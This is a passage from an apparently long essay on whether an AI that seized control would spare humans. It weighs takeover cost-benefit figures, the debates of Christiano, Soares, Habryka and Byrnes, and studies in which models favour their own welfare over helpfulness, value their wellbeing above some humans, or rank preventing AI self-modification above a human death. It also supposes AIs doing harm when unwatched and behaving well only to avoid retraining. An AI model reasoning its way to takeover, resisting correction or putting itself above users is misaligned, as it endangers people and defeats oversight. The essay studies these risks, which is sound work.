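| It has won, and keeps humans only as digital copies | About a trillionth |
| It has won, and keeps them physically alive | Less than a billionth |
| It has won, but loses 10 percent of its value with each year's delay | Almost a hundredth, for a month's delay |
| Killing humans would raise its chance of winning by one percentage point | About a hundredth |
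| Rivals would take a tenth of its total value if it slowed down | A tenth |

These figures assume that the AI acts on its preferences, however small, which people and organisations often fail to do. A company might sincerely prefer to keep the hedgehogs in its car park alive but never get round to telling the contractor about them. Greenblatt thinks AIs running a huge industrial expansion might attend better to such details, but he lists neglect as one reason a small motive might not be enough.

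He puts the chance of a larger motive, worth more than a thousandth, at perhaps 30 percent. Such a motive would outweigh most of the ordinary drawbacks of building around humans, but not a one-percentage-point drop in the chance of winning. Overall, he guesses that an AI takeover would kill about half of all people on average, with roughly a 25 percent chance of extinction. He calls the notes low-effort and the subject very speculative, and the percentages are best read as a sign of which dangers he takes most seriously.

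### Diminishing and constant returns

How much the AI would give up by helping humans also depends on how much it values more resources once it already has many. Suppose an AI has two goals, running computations and helping humans flourish, and the second counts for a thousandth as much as the first. The table shows how it would divide its resources if both goals had the same kind of returns.

| How value grows with the resources spent on a goal | Share that goes to humans |
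|---|---|
| In proportion | None |
| With the square root | About a millionth |
| With the logarithm | About a thousandth |

If value grows in proportion to resources, returns are constant. The billionth unit spent on computation does as much good, by the AI's standards, as the first. A unit spent on humans always does a thousandth as much, so humans get nothing, however rich the AI becomes. If value instead grows with the square root or logarithm of resources, returns diminish. Each additional unit spent on computation adds less value, until the AI values spending the first unit on humans more.

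Bare survival differs a little from flourishing, because it takes only a small, roughly fixed amount of resources, and people die if the AI doesn't provide it. Even an AI with constant returns on computation might therefore spend resources on it. A reader of Greenblatt's notes gave the example of an AI that loses one point for each human it kills and gains 1,000 points for each star it can use. It would lose eight billion points by killing everyone, which is the value of eight million stars. The reader concluded that such an AI would slow its expansion to avoid killing people.

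But there may be 10²⁰ stars or more within eventual reach. If sparing humanity meant giving up even a trillionth of them, the AI would lose 100 million stars, worth 100 billion points, so it would kill everyone. This is slightly surprising, because the AI doesn't seem to place a low value on human life. It values each person as much as a thousandth of a star, and a thousandth of the Sun has about the mass of Jupiter. Its care for humans is still less than a ten-trillionth of everything it values, because it wants so many stars and wants the last one as much as the first.

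If instead the AI could get nearly everything it wanted from the first million galaxies, the last 100 million stars would be almost worthless to it and the humans would be safe. But an AI with many goals may not be in this position. Once it has largely satisfied the goals with diminishing returns, it will put whatever is left into any goal whose returns stay constant. If it has even one such goal, the value it gives up by sparing humans won't shrink as its resources grow.

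### Users, approval and a trillion other minds

So far we have assumed that the AI cares about all humans. Training that rewards helpfulness might produce narrower care, for example only for the AI's users or only for their approval.

Some evidence suggests that present models are oriented toward users in particular. Anthropic gives its Claude models choices between improving their own circumstances and being more useful. According to *Task Preferences*, a summary of results for Mythos Preview, that model chose its own welfare over a minor gain in helpfulness 83 percent of the time, more often than any other model tested. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5, a later model, was somewhat more willing than its predecessors to favour the user. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos*, notes that Mythos 5 cited the user's benefit in 73 percent of its choices, including when it chose to improve its own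 circumstances, compared with at most 48 percent for other models. He was also struck by how little the size of the stakes affected its choices. Anthropic trained these models to be helpful, so their answers may show only that the training worked.

Some researchers want AIs to care about particular people. The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS Research Roundup* (2026) describes a framework called Eigenism, in which an AI has more reason to care about a person the more history they share, such as private conversations and joint projects. The Center argues that personalisation therefore makes AI safer, and that large generic models serving millions of people are dangerous because they lack such ties. Even if this worked, an AI that took over would share no history with billions of people, and it might shelter those it knew while letting its factories kill everyone else.

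An AI like that would need wider scope, and reasoning from consistency might provide it. As with the woman and her dog, the result depends on why the AI cares. If it wants its users to do well because they can suffer, it has the same reason to care about everyone else. If it wants high ratings, the humans matter only as a source of ratings, and it could get higher ones by running crude simulated people who praise it constantly. Comparing users with non-users would not correct that, because the AI never cared about the users themselves.

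If an AI already cares about all humans, widening its concern further does not help them and may harm them. Suppose its care is worth 1 part in 100 million of its total value, and this fixed amount is shared among everyone it cares about. Suppose also that sparing humans means giving up 1 part in a billion of that total value. While the AI cares only about the eight billion humans, its care for them is worth ten times what it would give up, so it spares them. If it then concludes that a trillion other minds, perhaps digital ones, matter just as much, humans become less than 1 percent of those it cares about. Their share of the care falls to about 1 part in 12.6 billion of its total value, which is too little for the AI to spare them for their own sake.

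In this example, 72 billion minds, rather than a trillion, would be enough to bring the humans' share down to the price, and people slaughter more land animals than that every year. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that decides nearly all life forms count equally as people, and so builds a paradise for nematodes. The world's soil contains some 400 quintillion of these tiny worms, so if the AI divided a fixed amount of care equally among every worm and human, humans together would get about one part in 50 billion.

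With per-head concern, the humans' part would stay at 1 in 100 million despite the newcomers. But the trillion other minds would have a claim about 125 times as large as the humans'. If those minds could make better use of the Earth, or if the AI could use it to create more of them, its concern for them would become a reason to get rid of the humans, somewhat as a well-meaning government might clear rabbits from a valley to build a hospital. The AI could even regard a delay as cruel.

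### Care of the right kind

Yudkowsky and Soares think the question of how an AI would care about humans comes before the question of how much. On the website of *If Anyone Builds It*, they argue that the AI would have to care in precisely the right way, and that few ways of caring would qualify. If so, widening the AI's concern or giving it more weight would not make up for caring in the wrong way.

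They distinguish two ways an attempt to give an AI human values might partly succeed. The AI might have all the right values but give them little weight, so that it attends to humans only after satisfying its other desires. Or it might have only some of the right values. They expect something more like the second, and illustrate it with an AI that values everything humans do except novelty. It would find the best possible day and make everyone live through it over and over. If that AI's care for humans had more weight, it would only devote more resources to repeating the day.

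Even a desire for free people to get what they want can mean many things. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that an AI might grant every wish until somebody wished for the end of humanity. It might also fulfill spiteful wishes as faithfully as loving ones, or govern people forever by the values of the 2020s. The AI's other preferences would affect how it cared for humans, too. People who love nature would still change the parasites that eat other animals alive if they could, and an AI that liked humans might want to change humans as well.

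In the formula from earlier, *w* and *g* multiply each being's good. Yudkowsky and Soares are worried about what the AI would take that good to be. Susan has the same problem with animals. She supports factory farming because she thinks existing is always better than not existing, so caring more about animals would make her support more farms. Greater weight can be dangerous in these cases. An AI that misunderstood humans and gave them a trillionth of its concern might leave them alone because that took the least effort, while one that gave them a tenth would have the motive and the resources to "improve" them according to its mistaken idea of their good.

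Christiano answers that people who try to help others usually notice if the help is unwelcome, and try something else if the recipients strongly dislike the plan. Respecting a creature's preferences normally includes respecting its autonomy, and it takes no deep philosophy to see that humans don't want to die. Christiano grants that some utilitarians might impose help that its recipients regarded as no better than murder, but he thinks most people would ask first. He compares humans to a weaker species wondering what slightly kind new arrivals will do. The arrivals have no reason to kill anyone, so they may just let the species carry on with a trillionth of the universe.

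Soares replied that weak creatures may not have consistent preferences. They might agree to each step of a series of changes and end up somewhere they would have rejected at the start. He also doubted that humans are as kind as Christiano believes. He wrote that he might pay $5 to give all the fish in the world what they want, but not if he could instead spend it helping them develop into creatures that understood friendship. He suspected that most human kindness is mixed with this urge to interfere.

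They disagree less than one might expect about how much weight an AI's care would need. Soares accepted that if an AI used a trillionth of its resources to satisfy weak agents' preferences in precisely the right way, people now alive would have a decent chance of an enjoyable future. During the exchange he also moved somewhat toward the view that an AI would warp existing humans in some direction it preferred rather than kill them.

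Christiano seems to have the stronger argument about whether people would survive. Many more kinds of care would stop an AI from killing people than would lead it to help them flourish, and an AI that had learned from human writing would almost certainly know that people want to live. His reply gives less reason to expect a good life afterwards, since an AI could consult people about everything and still bias the outcome. He doesn't claim otherwise, and he thinks a takeover would probably be a terrible mistake even if nobody died.

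The reader who gave the example of the stars also thought that, if an AI took over, there was only about a 1 percent chance that training had given it the right sort of care. The reader argued that developers skilful enough to give an AI such a specific motive would probably have been able to prevent the takeover. This argument has some force, but it assumes that the right sort of care is hard to produce by accident, and Christiano argues that tiny amounts of it may be easy to produce.

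### What present models will trade

Researchers have tried to measure how language models trade human interests against one another and against an AI's own. The best-known attempt is by Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They gave 23 models pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and asked which implied state of the world the model would prefer. From the answers they estimated a utility for each outcome, treating it as a range of values with an average *μ* and a spread *σ*. The model's chance of choosing *x* over *y* is then

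P(*x* over *y*) = Φ( (*μx* − *μy*) / √(*σx*² + *σy*²) )

where Φ turns a gap into a probability. If the averages are equal, the model chooses each outcome half the time. If they differ by as much as the combined spread in the denominator, it chooses the better one about 84 percent of the time.

A single set of utilities fitted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. The largest models preferred *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x* in fewer than 1 percent of the triples tested. Mazeika and colleagues also varied the quantities in their questions, such as the number of lives saved in different countries, and found that utility often rose with the logarithm of the quantity. They used these curves to work out exchange rates. OpenAI's GPT-4o appeared to treat one life in Japan as worth about ten in the United States. It also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class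 American, and the wellbeing of other AIs above that of some humans.

A small preference can produce a ratio as large as ten to one if utility rises with the logarithm of the number of people saved. Suppose that saving ten times as many people raises an outcome's utility by one point, and that saving one Japanese person scores one point more than saving one American. Saving ten Americans would then score the same as saving one Japanese person. If the model were more sensitive to numbers, so that ten times as many people added four points, the same one-point preference would give a ratio of only about 1.8 to one. The extreme exchange rates may therefore come partly from the same indifference to numbers that people showed in the survey about drowning birds.

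The results also depend on how the question is worded. One critic, who reran part of the experiment with the published code, suspected that the models were comparing two pieces of news rather than deciding whom to save. The original question was, in effect, whether the model preferred 600 people of one religion being saved or 500 of another. When the critic added to the question that the people in the other option would die, GPT-4o's rate fell from 6.2 American lives for one Japanese life to 1.7, and from 5.9 Christian lives for one atheist life to 1.4. Mantas Mazeika replied that he and his colleagues had meant to compare states of the world, but he agreed that the models have no single utility function. He added that the rates moved much closer to one when models could reason before answering. That would mean the models valued different groups of humans more equally, but the rates don't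 measure how much humans count against an AI's other ends.

The finding that GPT-4o is selfish would tell us more about *w*, but it is also doubtful. In a smaller test, the critic found that GPT-4o-mini valued extra years of healthy life much more when they went to "you" than when they went to "you (an AI assistant...)", and less still when they went to an AI assistant described in the third person. The model may not have processed "you" as referring to an AI.

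Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, tested whether such trade-offs stay the same when the task changes. They asked five models to compare 50 outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task. The broad order of the outcomes stayed much the same. But for a typical pair, the highest exchange rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the lowest, and the rankings within human life, animals and the AI's own survival were among the least stable. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one human death for six of the seven world regions where the death could occur. It did so for two regions when writing a video script and for none in the other three contexts.

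A factor of 2.47 is small compared with the range for the share of its resources an AI might have to give up to spare humans, which runs from a trillionth to a tenth. If these tests measured an AI's care against everything else it wanted, an answer within a factor of a thousand would be useful. The greater problem is that the model's choices may not reveal anything it would act on.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, looked for such an effect in seven models. They first confirmed that each model had consistent preferences among outcomes, mostly lives saved across various countries, religions and animal species. They then asked it to write essays, grant abstracts, translations and reports on technical failures for a competition. If its entry won, a sponsor would fund either an outcome the model had ranked high or one it had ranked low. Other models judged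 the entries without knowing which outcome was at stake.

The entries written for a preferred outcome won 51.2 percent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. When Zhou and Ackerman told the models how important it was to do well, the entries won 76.8 percent of the time, so the models could evidently do better work and the judges could recognise it. Entries written for a plainly harmful cause won only 40.5 percent of the time against entries with no cause. The models therefore seemed to hold back when success would do harm, but they didn't try harder to save the lives they had said they preferred to save.

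Swapping one nationality for another tests the gradient more than the weight. A preference too weak to affect an essay might also still affect a choice between killing people and leaving them alone. But performance was also no better with a preferred outcome at stake than with no outcome at stake, and that comparison comes closer to testing weight.

The evidence that models have stable goals of their own that could compete with human interests is no stronger. In *Beyond Mimicry*, Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) gave models trade-offs involving shutdown, deletion, reduced computing power and free time. Of 48 pairings of a model with a type of trade-off, only five showed a meaningfully coherent preference, and 26 showed no detectable trade-off. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* reports a more alarming result. Its researchers trained short texts to be as attractive as possible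 to a model, and in contrived settings models chose such a text over saving a human life. One of the texts describes warm sunlight, fresh bread and a loved one's hand. The training searched for whatever words would win a hypothetical comparison, so the result may show that certain words can distort a model's choices rather than that the model would let someone die for a pleasant text.

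## Whether an AI's reflection would supply the weight

The hopeful argument is about what an AI would prefer after reflecting on its values, which tests on present models can't show. Researchers have mostly predicted that weak care would persist, that it would disintegrate, or that the AI's other preferences would distort or remove it. The care would not grow in any of these outcomes.

### Care that persists

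An AI that could rewrite its own preferences would have to use its existing preferences to decide what to change. In *Humans tend to get kinder as they get smarter or wiser*, a page on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that wants only to build tiny titanium cubes. However clever it became, it would not swap that goal for friendship or justice, because it would then build fewer cubes. They use the example to argue that intelligence doesn't make an AI kind. But by the same reasoning, an AI that is already kind should stay kind. If it wants humans to do well, it has a reason to go on wanting that, since humans would probably do worse if it stopped.

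The AI would want other things too, and it would have more resources for each of them if it stopped caring about humans. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (2025), Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who studies AI designs modelled on the brain, tentatively expects an AI with two competing desires to keep both and divide its time and resources between them, provided both have diminishing returns.

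A small calculation shows why. Suppose an AI gives a share *x* of its resources to humans and the rest to computation, and rates the result as

*s* × ln *x* + (1 − *s*) × ln(1 − *x*)

where *s* is how much humans count out of a total of 1. The rating is highest when *x* equals *s*, so an AI with an *s* of 0.001 gives humans a thousandth of its resources, which it rates at −0.0079. If it raised its *s* to 0.01, its future self would give humans 1 percent, and the present AI rates that at −0.0146. If it lowered its *s* to 0.0001, the rating would be −0.0093. Both changes look worse to it than staying as it is. Care that survived for this reason would therefore stay as weak as it began.

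Christiano bases his case for persistence on humans. He doesn't believe that, given enough time to reflect, they would collectively eliminate 99 percent of their kindness to existing beings. Even a loss that large might leave enough kindness for an AI to spare humans. If kindness began at one part in a million, the remaining 1 percent would be one part in 100 million, still ten times the most he thinks an AI would give up by sparing them. But people would reflect with human feelings, so his expectation applies to an AI only to the extent that its mind works like theirs.

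### Care that comes apart

Christiano was replying to Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong. Habryka finds it plausible that an AI of roughly human ability would care about the preferences of existing weak agents. He doesn't expect that care to last as the AI thinks harder, because "existing", "weak" and "preferences" may all turn out to be confused ideas. He suspects his own kindness would change in the same way. After enough thought, he might see no reason to favour the beings who happened to be alive in 2022 over better ones that could exist instead, and he isn't sure what it means for a rat to want something.

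Habryka compares this to the loss of belief in gods. A person from a premodern society might be shocked to hear that their descendants would do nothing for the gods in the sky or the spirits that make plants grow. The descendants no longer think in terms of gods, and they don't feel that they have become harsh or given up part of their values. Habryka also expects the process to be chaotic enough that he might disagree with other humans about where it ended.

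Byrnes raises a related worry in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (2026). He thinks people distinguish advice from manipulation by picturing free will as something with no outside cause. The better an AI could predict what makes people want things, the less sense that picture would make to it, until respecting someone's choices seemed no more meaningful than respecting a pile of rocks. Byrnes isn't sure how much this matters, because an intuition can survive knowledge that contradicts it. A NASA engineer who calculates the Moon's path can still see it as following them home, and people who reject free will in theory mostly still treat their friends as free.

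The comparison with gods is imperfect, because people stopped sacrificing to Apollo when they decided he didn't exist, whereas an AI that revised its concept of a human would still be dealing with creatures that could suffer. Revising a concept also need not end an attachment, since biologists still loved their dogs after finding that species have no sharp boundaries. But Habryka's argument doesn't require the AI to decide that humans are unreal. The AI might decide that something else fits its care better, such as a mind that is more humanlike, by the AI's standards, than any human. Strong attachments resist this kind of revision, as Godwin found when he argued for saving an archbishop over one's own father. A preference that makes up a millionth of what the AI wants might give way easily.

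### Care that other preferences reshape

Yudkowsky and Soares suppose, for the sake of argument, that a young AI picks up a slight preference for free people getting what they want. In a footnote to *If Anyone Builds It*, they add that they mostly wouldn't expect such a preference to survive once the AI began reflecting and modifying itself.

Yudkowsky and Soares explain why in *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*, on the same website. Evolution shaped people to spread their genes, but hardly anyone who learns this devotes their life to donating sperm or eggs. People judge their desires by human standards, and most would rather love a few children. An AI would judge its desires by whatever odd standards training had left it with. Accidents would matter too. Yudkowsky and Soares know several people who trace their philosophy of life to a thought they had one day when they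 were about six, and who doubt they would have developed that philosophy otherwise.

Their main example of a good trait that reflection might remove is curiosity. An AI could notice that its urge to explore is a crude way of finding useful information, and replace it with a calculation of what each piece of information is worth. Humans would object because they are fond of being curious, but the AI might not share that fondness. In *Won’t AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, also on the book's website, they write that an AI could undo any early progress toward humane goals "in an afternoon" if it decided it preferred other goals.

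Calculation can easily replace curiosity, because curiosity is useful for something else, but it can't replace wanting humans to do well for their own sake. However, if training rewarded kindness because it led to high ratings, the AI might see its kindness as a crude way of getting ratings and drop it.

This prediction is also in some tension with the example of the titanium cubes. If an AI protects its goals, it should protect its care for humans too. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that the cube-builder has only one goal, while a real AI would start with many conflicting drives and would lose some of them in resolving the conflicts. That seems right, but it makes the result hard to predict rather than reliably bad. Care for humans could even be one of the drives that survive. But with millions of other preferences, its survival would be luck, and the hopeful argument needs a reason to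 expect it.

### What strengthened human concern, and whether an AI would have it

Premise 4 of the hopeful argument is that reflection would do to an AI's care what it did to human empathy. Several things other than argument may have helped human concern outweigh self-interest, so the analogy depends on whether a powerful AI would have them too.

| What may have helped human concern prevail | Would a powerful AI have it? |
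|---|---|
| Feelings that return whenever someone suffers | Depends on training |
| Conscience and self-respect | Depends on training |
| Other people who punish cruelty | Not from humans; perhaps from other AIs, for their own benefit |
| Falling prices | Probably, but cheaper kindness is no weightier |
| Beneficiaries with power of their own | Only while the AI still needs humans |

### Feelings that keep returning

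Byrnes thinks that people constantly consult their innate feelings when they reason about morality. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), he says that people who meet a strange new case think about it from one angle after another, checking each time how it makes them feel, until they reach a view.

Byrnes imagines a button that rewards whoever presses it and hurts aliens so far away that nobody will ever find out. Pressing it would still feel bad to him, because thinking about the aliens' suffering is unpleasant in the same immediate way as stubbing a toe. He suggests that the brain learns compassion mainly when other people are physically present, and largely stops updating it when they are not. Otherwise people would gradually learn that they can cheat absent friends and feel fine. An AI whose rewards depend only on its visible behaviour lacks this protection. Each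 time it does harm unnoticed and gets a reward, it learns that harm is acceptable unless somebody is watching.

Language models don't fit this account neatly, since they have no innate social drives but mostly behave decently. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, Byrnes attributes their decency to imitating people. Training an AI to achieve results by any available means works against this, because such an AI can go from the idea that human happiness is good to a plan to drug the human. He expects imitation to matter less as developers rely more on such training. One reader pointed out that its share of training is already growing, and suggested that an AI that starts with humanlike goals might keep them.

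Another reader, replying to Byrnes's earlier essay, argued that models already do something much like consulting their instincts. When Claude reasons about an unfamiliar case, it draws on moral intuitions that presumably come from the human writing it learned to predict and from later training on written principles. The reader added that innate drives had not done very well on their own. For most of history, people lived alongside slaves without being much troubled by their suffering, and wide compassion came partly from culture and reasoning. Byrnes conceded that he might be missing something, but he thought such ideas catch on only because they appeal to compassion people already have, which is why nobody campaigns for trees to have an even number of leaves.

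The reader is probably right that learned intuitions can guide a model's judgement, but they may do less to make it give anything up. Human writing contains many descriptions of what a kind person would do, and a model could learn them while giving kindness very little weight, much as ethicists condemned eating meat far more often than they avoided it. A model's learned reactions might also appear only in settings that resemble its training, such as a conversation with someone in distress, and not when it is planning where to put power stations.

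*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, a response to the central argument of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, accepts that people will find it harder to predict how less humanlike motives apply in new cases. It offers some reassurance by pointing to how well developers have aligned present systems and how well machine learning already handles unfamiliar inputs. These successes are a reason to expect decent behaviour to carry over into new situations, but not to expect an AI to give up more for humans than it did before.

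### What psychopaths show about intelligence

Sumner's claim can be tested against McCluskey's view that psychopaths can empathise but usually don't. McCluskey cited an AI search engine for this view, but there is better evidence for it. In 2013 Harma Meffert and her colleagues scanned 18 psychopathic offenders as they watched films of hands caressing, hitting or pushing away other hands. Brain regions involved in sharing other people's experiences responded less than in a comparison group. The difference became much smaller when the researchers asked the offenders to try to feel what the people in the films felt. In 2010 Maaike Cima and her colleagues had reported that psychopathic offenders judged moral dilemmas much as other people did.

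These men could apparently share other people's feelings when they tried and could tell right from wrong, but they were not much inclined to act on either ability. Greater intelligence wouldn't obviously help. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that a serial killer who becomes cleverer and more disciplined is likely to become more dangerous. At the other extreme, *Not just for therapy chatbots* cites a 2017 study by Vekaria and colleagues in which people who had done something as altruistic as donating a kidney tended to score higher on concern for others and lower on coldheartedness. Both groups suggest that how much people will give up for others has more to do with feeling than with reasoning ability.

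The test is strong evidence against the idea that intelligence creates care from nothing. It is weaker evidence about the hopeful argument, which starts with an AI that cares a little. Many psychopaths may also have no wish to reconsider their values, so we learn little from them about what reflection does. It would be more useful to know whether people with weak but real empathy give up more for others after years of thinking about how to live.

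### Conscience and the wish to be admirable

Byrnes's account does include one way reflection could make care weightier. He thinks the human brain has what he calls Approval Reward, which makes me feel good when someone is pleased with me and bad when they are annoyed. The same reaction spreads to situations where that person is absent and I only imagine what they would think. Because it responds to my thoughts as well as my actions, I can feel proud of wanting the right thing and ashamed of wanting the wrong one. This is close to Adam Smith's explanation of why a man would not let a hundred million strangers die to save his finger.

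People can therefore want different desires from the ones they have, and can plan against the ones they dislike, as the lazy man did with his monthly payment to a relief fund. In Byrnes's account, reflection should change an AI with something like Approval Reward as much as it changes humans, and perhaps more, because the AI would have more power to alter itself. Without something like Approval Reward, an AI's wishes about its own desires would match those desires. An AI that wanted cubes would want to want cubes, and reflection would mainly make it better at getting them.

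A little care for humans would therefore not be enough. An AI would also have to regard that care as one of its better qualities and competing motives as something to overcome. Current models do talk about themselves in roughly this way. Byrnes says they behave to some extent as if they had Approval Reward, because they imitate people who have it, but he takes no position on whether this would last in more powerful models. He doesn't expect AIs that learn mainly from rewards to have Approval Reward unless developers build it in on purpose, which nobody yet knows how to do.

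The wish for approval can also weaken compassion, depending on whose approval one imagines. One of Byrnes's readers described replacing their imagined judge with a fictional character of their own choosing. They had been unhealthily selfless, but now they felt proud of doing things for their own benefit, and the deaths of loved ones hardly affected them. This is one person's account of their own mind, but it is plausible. An AI that came to admire efficiency, or other AIs, could use reflection to get rid of its pity.

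By May 2026 Byrnes was less confident that conscience would restrain a powerful AI at all. In his essay on manipulation, he imagines an AI that wants as much pleasure in the world as possible and also wants to follow society's norms. It might follow every norm while slowly changing people's minds about what the norms should be, until they approved of a world with nothing in it but pleasure. It could sincerely believe it was giving good advice. Byrnes says he may be wrong and an AI with both desires might turn out fine.

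A rule about one's own conduct may also not carry over when an AI builds its successor. Someone who hates picking up insects can build a robot to do it, and an AI that merely disliked killing people itself might build another AI that didn't mind doing so. The right kind of conscience would cover what one builds too, because a person of real integrity would consider it dishonest to build a dishonest robot. Again, what an AI would do depends on what its training produced.

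### Enforcement, prices and power

Most people also behave well partly because others would shun or punish them if they didn't. Byrnes estimates that about 99 percent of people follow and enforce norms for the norms' own sake, which is enough to provide honest police and judges to deal with the rest. Humans could not shun or imprison an AI more powerful than all of them. Other AIs might be able to, but they would have most reason to enforce rules that protected AIs.

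Reputation might not help humans either. McCluskey thinks people sometimes protect animals to show one another that they are cooperative. He thinks they gain more by being kind to dogs than to octopuses, partly because dogs can show gratitude. He sees no obvious reason for superintelligences to impress one another by being kind to humans.

Christiano replies that even if human kindness is mainly a product of moral norms that people developed by living together, it reaches far beyond those who took part in that process. People care about animals, which never argued with anyone or punished anyone for breaking a promise. He concludes that the lack of a similar history among AIs doesn't settle the matter, and that anyone who thinks it does needs a more detailed theory of minds and culture. But his point is about how far kindness reaches, and people's concern for animals is usually so weak that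 they drop it when meat is cheap.

Another participant in the same discussions argued that people learned to care well because those they cared for could object. A medieval man with unlimited power would probably have made life miserable for the people he loved. Over many generations, wives, children and neighbours complained about being cared for badly, and some had enough power to insist on something better. An AI that learned from human writing would inherit some of what people learned this way. But if it took over and misunderstood what people needed, nobody could make it listen.

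The cause that transfers most easily from humans to AIs is a fall in how much one must give up to treat others well. In *Are Intelligent Agents More Ethical?*, McCluskey expects humans' place in an AI's moral circle to depend partly on how much the AI must give up to deal with them. If it had to give up little, everyone might well be saved, but the AI would care no more about humans than before, and the protection could end if it later had to give up more.

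Humans do have some power over AIs now. If users complain that a model is cruel, its developer can retrain it, much as politicians who wanted women's votes began to spend more on public health. This pressure could make an AI's care weightier, because developers can train models on cases where helping people means giving up another of the model's goals. But the care would have to become weightier before the AI was powerful enough to ignore complaints. After that, an AI that had behaved well only to avoid retraining would have no reason to continue.
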